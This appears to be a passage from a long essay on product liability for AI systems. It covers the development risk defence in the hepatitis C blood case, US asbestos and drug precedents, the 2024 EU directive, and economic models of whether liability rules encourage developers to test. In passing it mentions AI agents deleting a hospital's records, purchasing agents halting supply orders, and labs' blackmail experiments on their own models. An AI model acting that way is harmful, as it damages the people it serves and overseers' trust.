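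The European test is far stricter than the one that excused Dr Graham in *Roe*. His ignorance of deep dyeing wouldn't matter under it. Others already used the technique, so a defendant would have had great difficulty proving that nobody could have discovered the contamination.

In AI cases, the word "accessible" may cause the most trouble. In the *National Blood Authority* case, Mr Justice Burton suggested, without having to decide the point, that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal might be unpublished research held in one company's laboratory. If he was right, a developer could use the defence even though a rival had found the same flaw months earlier and told nobody. Letting the rival use the defence too would be perverse, because its own research was accessible to it. But the test disregards what an individual maker knew, so a court would have to rule explicitly that a company's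 private files count against it.

### The infected blood

The 114 claimants in the *National Blood Authority* case had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products on or after 1 March 1988, most of them during surgery, after childbirth or while being treated for a blood disorder. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the infection, and its lawyers put the risk at about 1% for each bag. Doctors also knew of the risk but rarely mentioned it to patients. Nobody had a test for the virus itself until Japan introduced one in late 1989, so before then the service could not tell which bags were infected.

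Burton first decided that the infected bags were defective, because the public was entitled to expect clean blood. He had heard more than twenty days of evidence about whether the service could have done more, but held that the answer made no difference.

The service then relied on the development risk defence. It argued that the defence applied unless accessible knowledge would have enabled somebody to find the defect in the particular bag. The claimants said the only issue was whether people knew that blood in general could carry the infection. They argued that the service's reading required adding the words "in the product" to the directive. The service replied that a neighbouring defence, for defects that arose after the product left the factory, clearly referred to the individual item.

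Burton thought the directive's wording could support either side and decided the case on its purpose, which was to protect consumers and make compensation easier to obtain. In his judgment, as it appears in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, a producer that knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk", even if it can't identify which items are defective. The defence covers only unknown risks. Burton added that a product with an occasional flaw "may qualify once", before anybody knows of the problem.

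The 1985 directive's defense for undiscoverable defects is very close to a one-bite rule for each hazard, except that it can excuse more than one injury. A court considers what could have been known when the maker put the product into circulation. Suppose a company sells 10,000 devices before anyone could discover a flaw that injures 1% of their owners. All 100 victims go uncompensated under the directive, including those injured years after the flaw is discovered.

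Other courts had already disagreed on the same problem. Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence to a mineral water producer after a bottle exploded because of damage that was technically impossible to detect. But in 1999 an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood containing HIV, from a donor who had caught the virus too recently for a test to show it. The Dutch decision is hard to reconcile with Burton's, because the blood bank knew about the risk and had put it at one in a million.

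No higher court reviewed Burton's reading in that case. The British government told Parliament that an appeal might have clarified the law but would have prolonged the claimants' uncertainty (Hansard, 2001). In two later cases about artificial hips, High Court judges disagreed with parts of his approach to what makes a product defective.

### Is an unpredictable model a known risk?

Suppose a medical chatbot invents a dangerous dose once in every 100,000 answers. If users ask it 20 million questions, the developer can expect about 200 such answers but can't tell in advance which they will be. The blood service was in almost exactly the same position. On Burton's view, the developer would pay for all the resulting injuries, because everybody in the field knows that chatbots make things up, while on the view he rejected it might pay for none.

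The harder case is a developer that knows only that large models sometimes do things nobody expected. A victim's lawyer would say that this unpredictability is the defect. The industry has documented it thoroughly, and a company that sells such a system anyway has chosen to take the risk, as the blood service did. The company could also have bought insurance, which Tesauro mentioned as one way producers can protect themselves against foreseeable risks.

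The developer would answer that the blood service knew far more than this. It knew which disease its product could transmit, how patients caught it and roughly how often. Knowing that something unexpected may happen is not knowledge of a defect in that sense. Everyone knows that a new drug may have undiscovered side effects. If that were enough to defeat the defence, no drug company could ever use it, though drugs were the reason for having it. Even the claimants' lawyers in the blood case accepted that the defence could protect a pioneering product whose harmful characteristic nobody had known about.

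Another difference is that an infected bag of blood was unlike the other bags, whereas every copy of a model is the same. This could help either side. A developer can't treat a bad answer as a rare faulty item that slipped past inspection, since the tendency to produce it was in the model from the start and anyone with the right test could have found it. But if nobody had thought of that test, the developer can argue that the whole product line had an unknown flaw, which the defence is meant to cover.

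The developer has the better argument about new kinds of failure, because on the victim's reading the defence would never apply to AI. Developers would still lose most cases, because METR's report and the companies' own documents already describe so many kinds of failure.

Even the purchasing agents that shut down a hospital's supply orders would be difficult to defend. If a patient injured by the shortage proved that the agents were defective, the burden would shift to the developer to prove that no accessible research had revealed the problem. On Tesauro's view, a single obscure paper could be enough to defeat the defense.

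### American courts and unknowable dangers

American product liability developed separately, but asbestos cases raised the same question. Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965, made sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had "exercised all possible care". This rule is easier to apply to a cracked bottle than to a product whose only alleged defect is a missing warning, because a maker can't warn of a danger that nobody knows about.

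The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) took the strictest position. The plaintiffs were workers exposed to asbestos and the families of workers who had died. The manufacturers wanted to argue that nobody knew, or could have known, that asbestos was dangerous when they sold their products. The court rejected that defense and treated them as if they had known of the danger, even if nobody could have. The only remaining issue was whether a warning would have made the products safer without making them less useful.

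Environmental Law Reporter (1983), in a digest of the case, reports the court's reasoning that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries and that a trial about what scientists could have discovered decades earlier would confuse a jury. The court also hoped that liability would encourage safety research. But the manufacturers' claim of ignorance was doubtful. The New Jersey Supreme Court noted that a federal judge in Texas had dated the industry's knowledge to the mid-1930s. Because these manufacturers may well have known of the danger, *Beshada* is a weaker precedent for making an innocent manufacturer pay than its broad language suggests.

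Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its earlier position. Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin several times between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child, and her adult teeth grew in gray. The manufacturer, Lederle, added a warning about tooth discoloration only in December 1963. It said that the side effect had been unknown until then. The court reasoned that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing", and held that a drug company has to warn only of dangers that it knew about or should have known about from information that was reasonably available or obtainable.

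Feldman still had a good case. In 1959 a researcher reported dark tooth staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who took massive doses of tetracycline, the drug family that includes Declomycin. Lederle's expert answered that these were unusual patients on unusual doses, and that Declomycin was too new for anyone to have seen its effect on permanent teeth. In November 1962 Lederle proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines, but the federal drug regulator wanted Declomycin left out for lack of clinical evidence. Eight doctors complained about the drug in 1963. The jury found for Lederle, but the Supreme Court sent the case back and required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been available, because the manufacturer was better placed to know.

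The evidence against Lederle resembles what an AI developer might face: early studies in unusual conditions, a similar problem in related products, and then complaints from users. Under *Feldman*, a company can't wait for conclusive proof. The court applied the same expert standard as *Borel* and expected manufacturers, at least in fields affecting public health, to look for information about how their products were being used.

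*Feldman* didn't overrule *Beshada*. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986) held that asbestos makers in the state still could not defend themselves by arguing that the danger was unknowable given the science of the time, even if they were the only manufacturers denied that defense. New Jersey therefore held one industry liable for unknowable dangers while excusing others.

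California's Supreme Court took the more common position in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), another asbestos case. It allowed manufacturers to present evidence that the danger was neither known nor knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when they sold the product. The court reasoned that strict liability was not meant to make a manufacturer the insurer of everyone its products hurt. It said this rule still differed from negligence. In a negligence case, a company could defend itself by showing that it reasonably judged a known risk too small to mention. Under *Anderson* it can still be liable, because the reasonableness of that decision doesn't matter if the danger was knowable.

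Strict product liability differs from negligence, but the difference doesn't help the first victim of an undiscoverable hazard. In *Feldman*, the New Jersey court admitted that the two kinds of liability may be "functional equivalents" in warning cases. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on product liability also limits claims about design and warnings to foreseeable risks. Liability remains fully strict only for manufacturing defects, where a product departs from its intended design.

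A plaintiff suing an AI developer might try to use that exception. The plaintiff would first have to establish that the software is a product, as the judge in *Garcia* accepted for a chatbot app. Suppose the developer has published a description of how its model is supposed to behave, and the model does the opposite. The plaintiff could argue that the model departed from its intended design, so foreseeability is irrelevant. The developer would reply that every copy behaves the same way, which is typical of a design defect. The developer's view fits the existing categories better, but those categories come from factory production, where the designer decides how a product will work and the production line sometimes fails to follow the design. It isn't obvious whether training a model corresponds to design or production.

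American law can also be more lenient than Burton was toward makers of products with known, unavoidable dangers. A comment to section 402A protects sellers who properly warn about products such as the rabies vaccine, which can cause serious harm but are well worth using. In *Brody v. Overlook Hospital* (1975), New Jersey's highest court refused to impose strict liability for blood infected with hepatitis, partly for this reason and partly because hospitals and charitable blood banks serve public health. In 2001, an English patient could recover for much the same injury. After *Feldman*, a commercial AI company probably could not rely on the charity exception, but a developer of a useful medical model might try the vaccine argument.

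### Software under the new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaced the EU's 1985 law. Under a correction published in May 2026, the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules continue to govern older ones. A model released earlier could come under the new directive if its developer later modifies it substantially, since the law treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

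Software now counts as a product under the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The law's recitals, its explanatory opening paragraphs, make clear that this includes AI, whether customers download the software or use it over the internet. The recitals also exclude mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. A developer whose chatbot gave fatal advice might argue that the harm came from information rather than software, though a court could answer that the software generated the information.

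Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. If the hospital whose patient records an agent deleted were in Lyon instead of Ohio, a patient who then received the wrong drug could sue for her injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The hospital could not sue under the directive for the lost records, because it isn't a natural person and the records were for professional use. A person who suffers only discrimination or financial loss has no claim either.

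The directive also leaves out free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. If a company builds an AI model supplied this way into a product it sells, the company is liable for the model's defects but the model's developer is not. Companies that use their own AI internally may still be covered, because the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, provided its first use in the EU is commercial.

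#### Proving the defect

People harmed by AI often can't show what went wrong inside the system, and the new directive helps them. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

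A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely. According to the recitals in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a person suing over an AI system can qualify without explaining how the system works.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and it can still plead the development risk defence afterwards. Under the recitals, however, a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A developer's long published catalogue of possible harms doesn't make a defective model safe, and it may defeat the defence by proving that the danger was already known.

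Another recital, on how courts should assess defectiveness, states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. This does not settle whether the development risk defence covers unpredictable models, because the defence comes into play only after a court has found a defect. A court could therefore find a model defective because it behaved unexpectedly and still accept the defence because nobody could have discovered the flaw. If the legislators had wanted unpredictability to defeat the defence in every case, they could have said so in the article that sets out the defence.

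Izquierdo Grau, writing about the Commission's earlier proposal, wanted the defence abolished for AI or read very narrowly, since otherwise a manufacturer could use its system's unpredictability as an excuse. That fear is exaggerated if courts follow Burton, because a manufacturer gets no protection when the type of failure is known, even if the system is unpredictable, but it is justified for new types of failure. Most respondents to the public consultation before the proposal wanted to keep the defence.

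#### Knowledge gained after the sale

Under the old law, knowledge mattered only up to when the product went into circulation. The biggest change is that the new defence also refers to the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. The developer of an online model can usually supply them until it withdraws the model.

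Suppose a company sells home-care robots in January 2027 and can send them updates at any time. In March, one robot injures its owner because of a flaw in its AI that nobody could yet have discovered. In June, a researcher publishes a method that reveals the flaw. In September, another of the robots injures its owner because of the same flaw.

| Rule | March injury | September injury |
|---|---|---|
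| 1985 rule, applied to this robot | Free failure | Free failure |
| 2024 rule, counting knowledge up to the injury | Free failure | Company pays |
| 2024 rule, counting knowledge throughout the period of control | Company pays | Company pays |
| National law without the defence | Company pays | Company pays |

The new article lists the moment of sale "or" the period of control, so the company might argue that proving ignorance at either time is enough. The corresponding recital mentions only the period of control, which makes that reading unlikely. Read literally, though, the period of control continues after the March injury, so a discovery in June would make the company liable for an accident it could not have prevented. A court will probably count knowledge only up to the injury, since the period of control matters because the company could have used what it learned.

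On that interpretation, the free failure ends when the danger becomes discoverable, even for robots already in people's homes. In the earlier example of 10,000 devices, owners injured after the discovery would now have a claim if the company could still have updated the devices. A company also can no longer avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale if the defect was caused by an update, or the lack of a safety update, within the company's control. But the recitals recognise that a company isn't responsible when an owner fails to install an update the company supplied. A developer that publishes a model's weights could argue that it is in the same position with every copy, having lost control of them as the tannery at Sawston lost control of its solvent.

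#### Countries without the defence

The new directive lets a member state keep an existing law that excludes the defence if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also abolish the defence for specific categories of products. It must show that the measure is proportionate and serves the public interest, and it normally has to wait up to six months while the Commission considers the measure. A government could use this power to make AI developers pay for undiscoverable defects without changing the law for drugs or cars.

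The law firm Reed Smith reported in its late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), that Finland would continue to exclude the defence altogether. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. None of these exceptions is specific to AI. Luxembourg also excluded the defence under the 1985 directive, but Reed Smith found no public progress there on a new law.

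At that point only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had taken no known steps. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Victims in a late state may have to rely on the old national law, because a directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company. Judges must interpret the old law in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

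In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims outside product liability. It would have helped people who sued over an AI system by presuming, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that the member states and Parliament were unlikely to agree. Businesses and victims of discrimination, who can't use the product rules, therefore depend mostly on national law. The directive would not have helped victims of an undiscoverable hazard, because the defendant would still have to have been careless.

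## Whether each rule rewards testing or ignorance

Most of the rules described so far excuse a developer, at least sometimes, for a danger it didn't know about. But what a developer knows depends partly on how much it tests. A company that cares only about profit would rather miss a hazard than pay to find it if missing it costs nothing. The New York Court of Appeals made the same complaint about the state's old rule for dogs, which it said gave owners little reason to learn what their animals were like.

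In the simplest economic model, strict liability removes the reward for ignorance, because a developer has to pay for harm whether or not it knew of the risk. It works less well when victims need the developer's own research to prove what hurt them.

### Shavell's model

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). In his model, people about to do something risky don't know whether an accident would cause a little damage or a lot, but they can find out before deciding how careful to be. They have no liability insurance and are risk neutral, which means they treat a 10% chance of losing $100,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) explain in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell found that strict liability leads such people to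 learn as much as society would want and then take the right amount of care.

Shavell explains the reasoning in a later textbook draft, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). People who pay for their own precautions and for all the harm they cause bear the same total cost as society does, so they minimise society's costs by minimising their own. This can mean accepting some accidents. In one of his examples, spending 3 on precautions cuts expected losses from 15 to 10, but spending another 3 cuts them only to 8, so spending 3 is best.

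Shavell concluded from his 1992 model that whether negligence leads people to learn the right amount depends on the details of the rule. He considered versions in which a court examines both whether the defendant became informed and how much care he took, and versions in which it examines only the care.

### A test that costs $2 million

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's new AI agent has a particular hazard. If it does and nobody fixes it, the agent will cause expected harm of $100 million. A $2 million test would reveal the hazard for certain, and a $20 million fix would remove it.

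Releasing the agent untested costs society 0.1 × $100 million, or $10 million on average. Applying the fix without testing costs $20 million. Testing first, and fixing the agent only if necessary, costs $2 million + 0.1 × $20 million = $4 million on average. Testing is the best choice, and would remain so as long as the test cost less than $8 million.

Under strict liability the developer faces these same costs. It compares $4 million with $10 million and runs the test.

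If liability required actual notice, the developer could release the agent untested and pay nothing for the harm, because it wouldn't know about the hazard. Testing would cost $2 million, with a 10% chance of revealing the need for a $20 million fix, for an average total of $4 million. So the developer wouldn't test, and its potential victims would bear the expected $10 million in harm.

Constructive notice falls somewhere in between. Let q be the developer's estimate, before release, of the chance that a court would fault it for the missing test if the hazard hurt someone. Releasing the agent untested then costs the developer 10q million dollars on average, so it runs the test only if 10q > 4, or q > 0.4.

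| Rule | Developer's expected cost if it doesn't test | Developer's expected cost if it tests and fixes when needed | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual notice | $0 | $4 million | No |
| Constructive notice, q = 0.3 | $3 million | $4 million | No |
| Constructive notice, q = 0.6 | $6 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $10 million | $4 million | Yes |

If courts always noticed and faulted a missing test, q would be 1 and negligence would work as well as strict liability does. But q can fall below the required 0.4 because a victim has several things to prove. Suppose she has a 60% chance of finding out that such a test was possible and, if she does, a 60% chance of persuading a jury that a reasonable developer would have run it. Then q is 0.36, and the developer skips the test.

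The threshold also rises with the price of the test. q has to exceed 0.7 at $5 million and 0.9 at $7 million, although the test is still worth running at either price. If the test costs almost nothing, like the afternoon of checking that would have caught the toddler's dose, a q of just over 0.2 is enough. Constructive notice is therefore least effective for expensive tests that are still worth their cost. A jury would probably also be slowest to call these tests ordinary care.

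Courts have trouble seeing some of the work of finding hazards. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't observe this, so it can't make it part of the standard of care, and negligence gives the driver too little reason to do it. Strict liability gives the driver the right incentive anyway. A court can usually learn whether an AI developer ran a particular test, but it will have much more trouble judging how hard the staff tried to imagine failures that nobody had seen before, which matters most for a first failure.

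### Too much testing, and tests that nobody pays for

A negligence rule can also lead companies to test too much, as Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 article. Suppose the fix in the example reduces the harm from $100 million to $30 million instead of removing it. Because some harm remains, finding the hazard before release now saves society only $5 million. But a developer that finds and fixes the hazard has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the remaining $30 million. If it is sure that a court would otherwise fault it, it would pay up to $8 million for the test. It would therefore buy a $6 million test even though the test saves society only $5 million.

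For AI, excessive testing seems a much smaller danger than too little testing. It arises only if the developer expects courts to be good at spotting missing tests, and the wasted money still gives the public some extra safety.

A bigger limitation is that the example has only one developer. Suppose three companies sell similar agents, and a $12 million test on any one of them would reveal whether all three have the hazard. Testing the agents and fixing them when necessary would cost $18 million in total, compared with $30 million of expected harm if nobody tests. But the test would save each company only $8 million, so none of them would pay $12 million for it alone, even under strict liability. Hemel (2016) similarly argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that a whole industry of rational firms may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution because no single firm gains enough from finding out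 whether it is worthwhile. That is also a reason for courts to look beyond industry custom, as Judge Hand did with the tugs' radios.

### Judging with hindsight

A court could keep the idea of reasonable care but stop accepting ignorance as an excuse. It would ask whether the product was reasonable given everything people know at the time of the trial. The New Jersey court came close to this in *Beshada*, when it treated the asbestos makers as if they had known of the danger. Omri Ben-Shahar, whose survey *Causation and Forseeability* (1997) has a section on unforeseeable accidents, took up the wider issue in a 1998 article, *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?*

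In the original example, a hindsight rule would make the developer test. Anyone who knew about the hazard would spend $20 million to prevent $100 million of harm, so a court would find it unreasonable to release the agent unfixed whenever the hazard was present, which in effect makes q equal to 1. The rule is still more lenient than strict liability. If the fix had cost $150 million, even a developer who knew about the hazard might reasonably have released the agent without it, and the victims would then recover nothing.

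The difficulty is deciding how much hindsight to use. By the time of the trial, people may have discovered the hazard and also invented a cheap fix that didn't exist when the developer released its agent. If the court assumes knowledge of both, it blames the developer for not using a remedy that nobody had. That might encourage research into remedies, but it can't encourage a company to run a test that would have told it nothing useful. (Hazards that no test can reveal raise separate issues about whether to release a system at all.)

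Jurors may apply some hindsight even if no rule requires it. In Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment, hindsight raised support for the precaution from 24% to 57%. If q rose in the same way, the developer in the example would run the test instead of skipping it. So the bias that defenders of negligence complain about may push developers towards the right decision. But it's an unreliable substitute for a good rule, because the same jurors might also blame a developer that had tested properly and found nothing.

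### When insurance makes information unwelcome

Shavell's result depends on developers being risk neutral and uninsured. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that developers who dislike risk and can buy liability insurance may prefer ignorance under strict liability as well as under negligence, even if the information is free.

To see why, suppose that the fix in the original example costs $70 million instead of $20 million, and that the law imposes strict liability. Testing, and fixing the agent if necessary, now costs $9 million on average. A developer that doesn't test can buy full insurance for $10 million if the insurer charges exactly the expected harm. Testing is $1 million cheaper on average, but it carries a 10% chance of a $72 million bill. A cautious company may well pay the extra $1 million for insurance to avoid that risk.

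The company can't solve this by testing first and insuring afterwards, because once it knows the hazard is present, fair insurance for the unfixed agent costs $100 million. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call the danger of learning that one belongs in the expensive class "classification risk".

In the model, a company's dislike of this risk counts as a real loss to society, so information can be bad for society as well as for the company. Someone who cares mainly about preventing injuries doesn't have to accept that assumption, and would conclude only that insurance can weaken the case for strict liability.

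It is less clear how much insurance matters in practice. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite evidence that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves, and other research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside company directors had to pay personally. They also note that liability policies are usually renewed every year, so an insurer can charge more after a bad record. That helps with familiar accidents but does little before a first failure, since a new hazard has no record of claims.

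The effect should be weaker for the largest AI companies, whose shareholders can spread their money across many firms, than for a start-up that a $72 million bill would destroy. It also depends on whether insurers can tell if a customer has investigated its own risks. In earlier work, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information about those risks is always worth having for the policyholder when insurers can't tell, but can be unwelcome when they can.

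### Makers who chose not to look

Makers of chemicals and drugs have had strong reasons to avoid research. A person who blames a product for an illness must usually prove that the product can cause that illness, which lawyers call general causation. This normally takes scientific studies. If nobody has done them, the victim is likely to lose, so a company that funds them may be producing evidence that will be used against it.

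Two law professors described this problem in 1997. Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* explained why a company may rationally decide against testing its product and disclosing the results. Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* argued that the causation requirement encourages makers to remain ignorant. Both professors wanted courts to relax the requirement. Berger would have held companies responsible for carelessly failing to develop and share important information about their products' risks.

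The history of the Dalkon Shield shows how a company can leave a safety question unanswered. A.H. Robins, a Virginia drug company, sold this contraceptive device in the early 1970s. It sat in the womb, and a string made of many fine strands hung down into the vagina. In 1971 Wayne Crowder, a quality-control supervisor, found that water could climb up inside the string, which meant bacteria might too. He suggested heat-sealing the ends, but his superior told him to leave the string alone. The company kept selling the device, and thousands of women later made claims for infections and other injuries. In *Tetuan v. A.H. Robins Co.* (1987), the Kansas Supreme Court upheld a large punitive damages award, citing evidence that the company had dropped or concealed studies when the results were unfavourable.

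The law did punish Robins in the end, but the evidence against it was so damaging partly because Crowder had done his experiment and told people about it. If nobody at the company had put the string in water, the plaintiffs would have had a harder case, although the device would have been just as dangerous.

According to the abstract of a 2004 article by Wagner, reproduced in Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public*, when the stakes are high, companies not only avoid research but also spend money discrediting public research that suggests their activities are harmful. In 2022, Wagner was still calling for liability rules that would force companies to investigate what they choose not to know, in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", which would use lawsuits to produce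 the missing research.

This history may apply only partly to AI. A cancer may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes, whereas an agent that deletes a hospital's records usually leaves evidence within minutes. The AI companies also would not have published so much alarming research about their own models, including the blackmail experiments, if they had simply wanted to stay ignorant.

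But a company can publish research on some dangers while neglecting others. The Raine family, for instance, accuses OpenAI of testing too little, not of failing to test at all. Ramakrishnan thinks the temptation not to investigate may be greater for AI companies than for other manufacturers. Makers of cars and chemicals have an additional reason to investigate because regulators can demand tests, order recalls or impose penalties. He sees no comparable regime for AI, although disclosure statutes in California and New York now add some pressure. He also warns against assuming that AI companies are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

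### Research that helps the victims

Ramakrishnan accepts that a negligence rule can discourage testing, because a developer's records may prove that it knew of a danger, but he thinks strict liability would at most partly solve this problem. Even when victims don't have to prove fault, evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish those awards, but he thinks that would do more harm than good, because ordinary compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

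His main objection is that strict liability makes evidence about causation more expensive for the developer. If a company's research shows that its model can cause a certain injury, the company has to pay every victim who can use that research. Under negligence, the company can still avoid paying if it acted reasonably.

For example, in the version with the imperfect fix, the test again costs $2 million and the fix $20 million, and the fix leaves $30 million of harm. Suppose that without the developer's research, victims have only a 50% chance of proving that its agent caused their injuries, but with the research they are certain to prove it.

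Testing is still the right choice for society because it lowers the expected cost from $10 million to $7 million. But under strict liability, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay only $5 million, because half the claims fail. If it tests, it expects to pay $7 million: $2 million for the test, $2 million for the fix, and $3 million to the remaining victims, who can now prove their case. It therefore doesn't test. Under negligence, a developer that tests and fixes the agent has taken reasonable care and owes the remaining victims nothing. Its expected cost is $4 million if it tests and $5q million if it doesn't, so it tests if q exceeds 0.8.

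In this case, a negligence rule can lead the developer to run a test it would skip under strict liability, but only if courts are very good at spotting missing tests. If q is 0.6, the developer skips the test under both rules.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing how to release a model. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can keep logs that may later show how a criminal used it. If it publishes the weights, the victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove that this model was involved. Under either negligence or strict liability, the developer may therefore prefer the release that is harder to trace, even if it is more dangerous. But under negligence, the developer must also consider that a jury may find it unreasonable to have published the weights. He argues that strict liability provides no such deterrent.

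Suppose running the model in-house would cause $10 million in expected harm, 90% of which victims could trace to the developer. Publishing the weights would cause $20 million, but victims could trace only 30%. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $9 million if it runs the model in-house and $6 million if it publishes the weights, even though publishing causes twice the expected harm. Under negligence, it pays nothing for running the model in-house if a court would find that choice reasonable. It expects to pay $6q million for publishing the weights, where q is now the chance that a court would call publication careless. The developer then keeps the model in-house unless publishing would add more than $6q million in profit.

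This is a good argument for negligence, partly because everyone can see how a developer released its model. A victim's lawyer doesn't have to search the company's files to learn that it published the weights. A test that nobody thought of is much harder to discover, so the argument is harder to apply to first failures than to release decisions.

Supporters of strict liability can also answer that both examples depend on victims having trouble proving causation. They could keep strict liability and change the rules of proof, as Wagner and Berger wanted for toxic products. If victims of the published model could recover for 90% of the harm as well, the developer would expect to pay $18 million for publishing the weights and would choose the safer release. But a court can't simply presume that a particular model was involved in every cyberattack, especially when criminals can choose among dozens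 of similar ones.

### Lawsuits as a source of information

The public also learns about dangerous products through lawsuits. In *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that negligence suits reveal more about how companies behave than strict liability suits do. To prove carelessness, a plaintiff has to investigate what the company tested, which warnings it received and why it rejected a precaution. Under strict liability, the plaintiff can win without most of this information, so there is less reason to look for it or publicise it.

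Lando makes a similar point about dog bites in *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule*. Under strict liability, a victim has no reason to report whether the dog was on a leash, because her compensation doesn't depend on it, but under negligence she generally does. Hemel applies the idea to society as a whole, arguing that every court decision about fault can teach other people something about avoiding accidents.

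The information can affect companies directly. Ramakrishnan quotes a book's summary of several empirical studies, which found that the risk to their reputation deters companies more than the money they may lose in court. He also cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped bring about car recalls. If AI developers fear headlines about ignored warnings more than damages awards, a rule that leads lawyers to look for those warnings may improve safety more than the earlier calculations suggest.

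Ramakrishnan takes the argument seriously but gives it limited weight. He thinks it is morally questionable to make an injured person with a good case spend more money and run a greater risk of losing so that everyone else can learn something. He also doubts that lawyers would stop investigating if victims no longer had to prove fault, because bad conduct increases the damages they can win. He cites the allegations of rushed testing in *Raine* and several other suits against OpenAI.

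Those allegations are weaker evidence than he suggests. Plaintiffs made them under the current mix of rules, when proving misconduct may decide the case, and they might not look as hard for it if it affected only the size of the award. The allegations are also unproven, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* could prevent a trial from testing them.

Jacob and Shapira's argument has a more serious problem when applied to first failures, because lawsuits reveal information only if somebody brings them. A victim who expects to lose because the hazard was unforeseeable may never sue, and then nobody examines the company's records. Any information also comes too late for the first victim, though it may give other developers notice before there is a second victim.

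In the simple version of Shavell's model, courts make no mistakes, so companies always take due care and are never found negligent. Victims would then have no reason to sue, and lawsuits would stop producing information. Negligence suits produce the most information when companies are careless or when it is unclear what reasonable care requires, and both are likely with a new technology.

### What each side has to assume

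Anyone who wants negligence to encourage testing has to assume that courts will notice and fault the tests that developers leave out. Anyone who relies on strict liability has to assume that victims can prove what caused their injuries without the developer's research, or that the law will help them to prove it. The example with the imperfect fix shows how the two assumptions interact, if the developer's research would make causation certain:

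| Victims' chance of proving causation without the developer's research | Does the developer test under strict liability? | When does it test under negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | If q exceeds 0.4 |
| 80% | Yes | If q exceeds 0.5 |
| 50% | No | If q exceeds 0.8 |
| 30% | No | Never |

When causation is easy to prove, strict liability leads developers to test without requiring a court to decide what they should have done. When causation is moderately hard to prove, a negligence rule can work better, but only if courts rarely miss negligent conduct. When causation is very hard to prove, neither rule is enough to make developers test.

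The injured patients in Ohio are probably near the top of the table. The hospital would know which agent had access to its files and could probably tell from its servers what the agent deleted. Strict liability would give that agent's developer a strong reason to look for the hazard before release. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a published model may be nearer the bottom.

By keeping fewer logs, a developer can sometimes make it harder for victims to prove that its system harmed them. A jury could treat that as careless in itself under a negligence rule, but under strict liability a court would need another way to discourage it, such as presuming causation when the developer failed to keep the records a victim needs.

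## Release decisions, innovation and harms too large to pay for

Better testing can't help when a hazard is undiscoverable, like the clash between purchasing agents that stopped a hospital's supply orders. But liability can still influence whether and when a developer releases a system and how many customers get it, and those choices determine how many people the hazard can affect.

### How much of a risky thing to do

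Economists use "activity level" to mean whether and how much people do a risky activity, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that a negligence rule can make people careful and still leave them doing too much of the risky activity.

His main example is driving. Careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, but under negligence they don't pay for the injuries. A driver may therefore go out "on a mere whim", even if the trip is worth less to him than the danger it creates for other people. Under strict liability he would have to pay, so he would make only the trips that were worth more to him than that danger. Careful taxi firms also owe nothing under negligence, so their fares leave out the cost of accidents and people take too many taxis.

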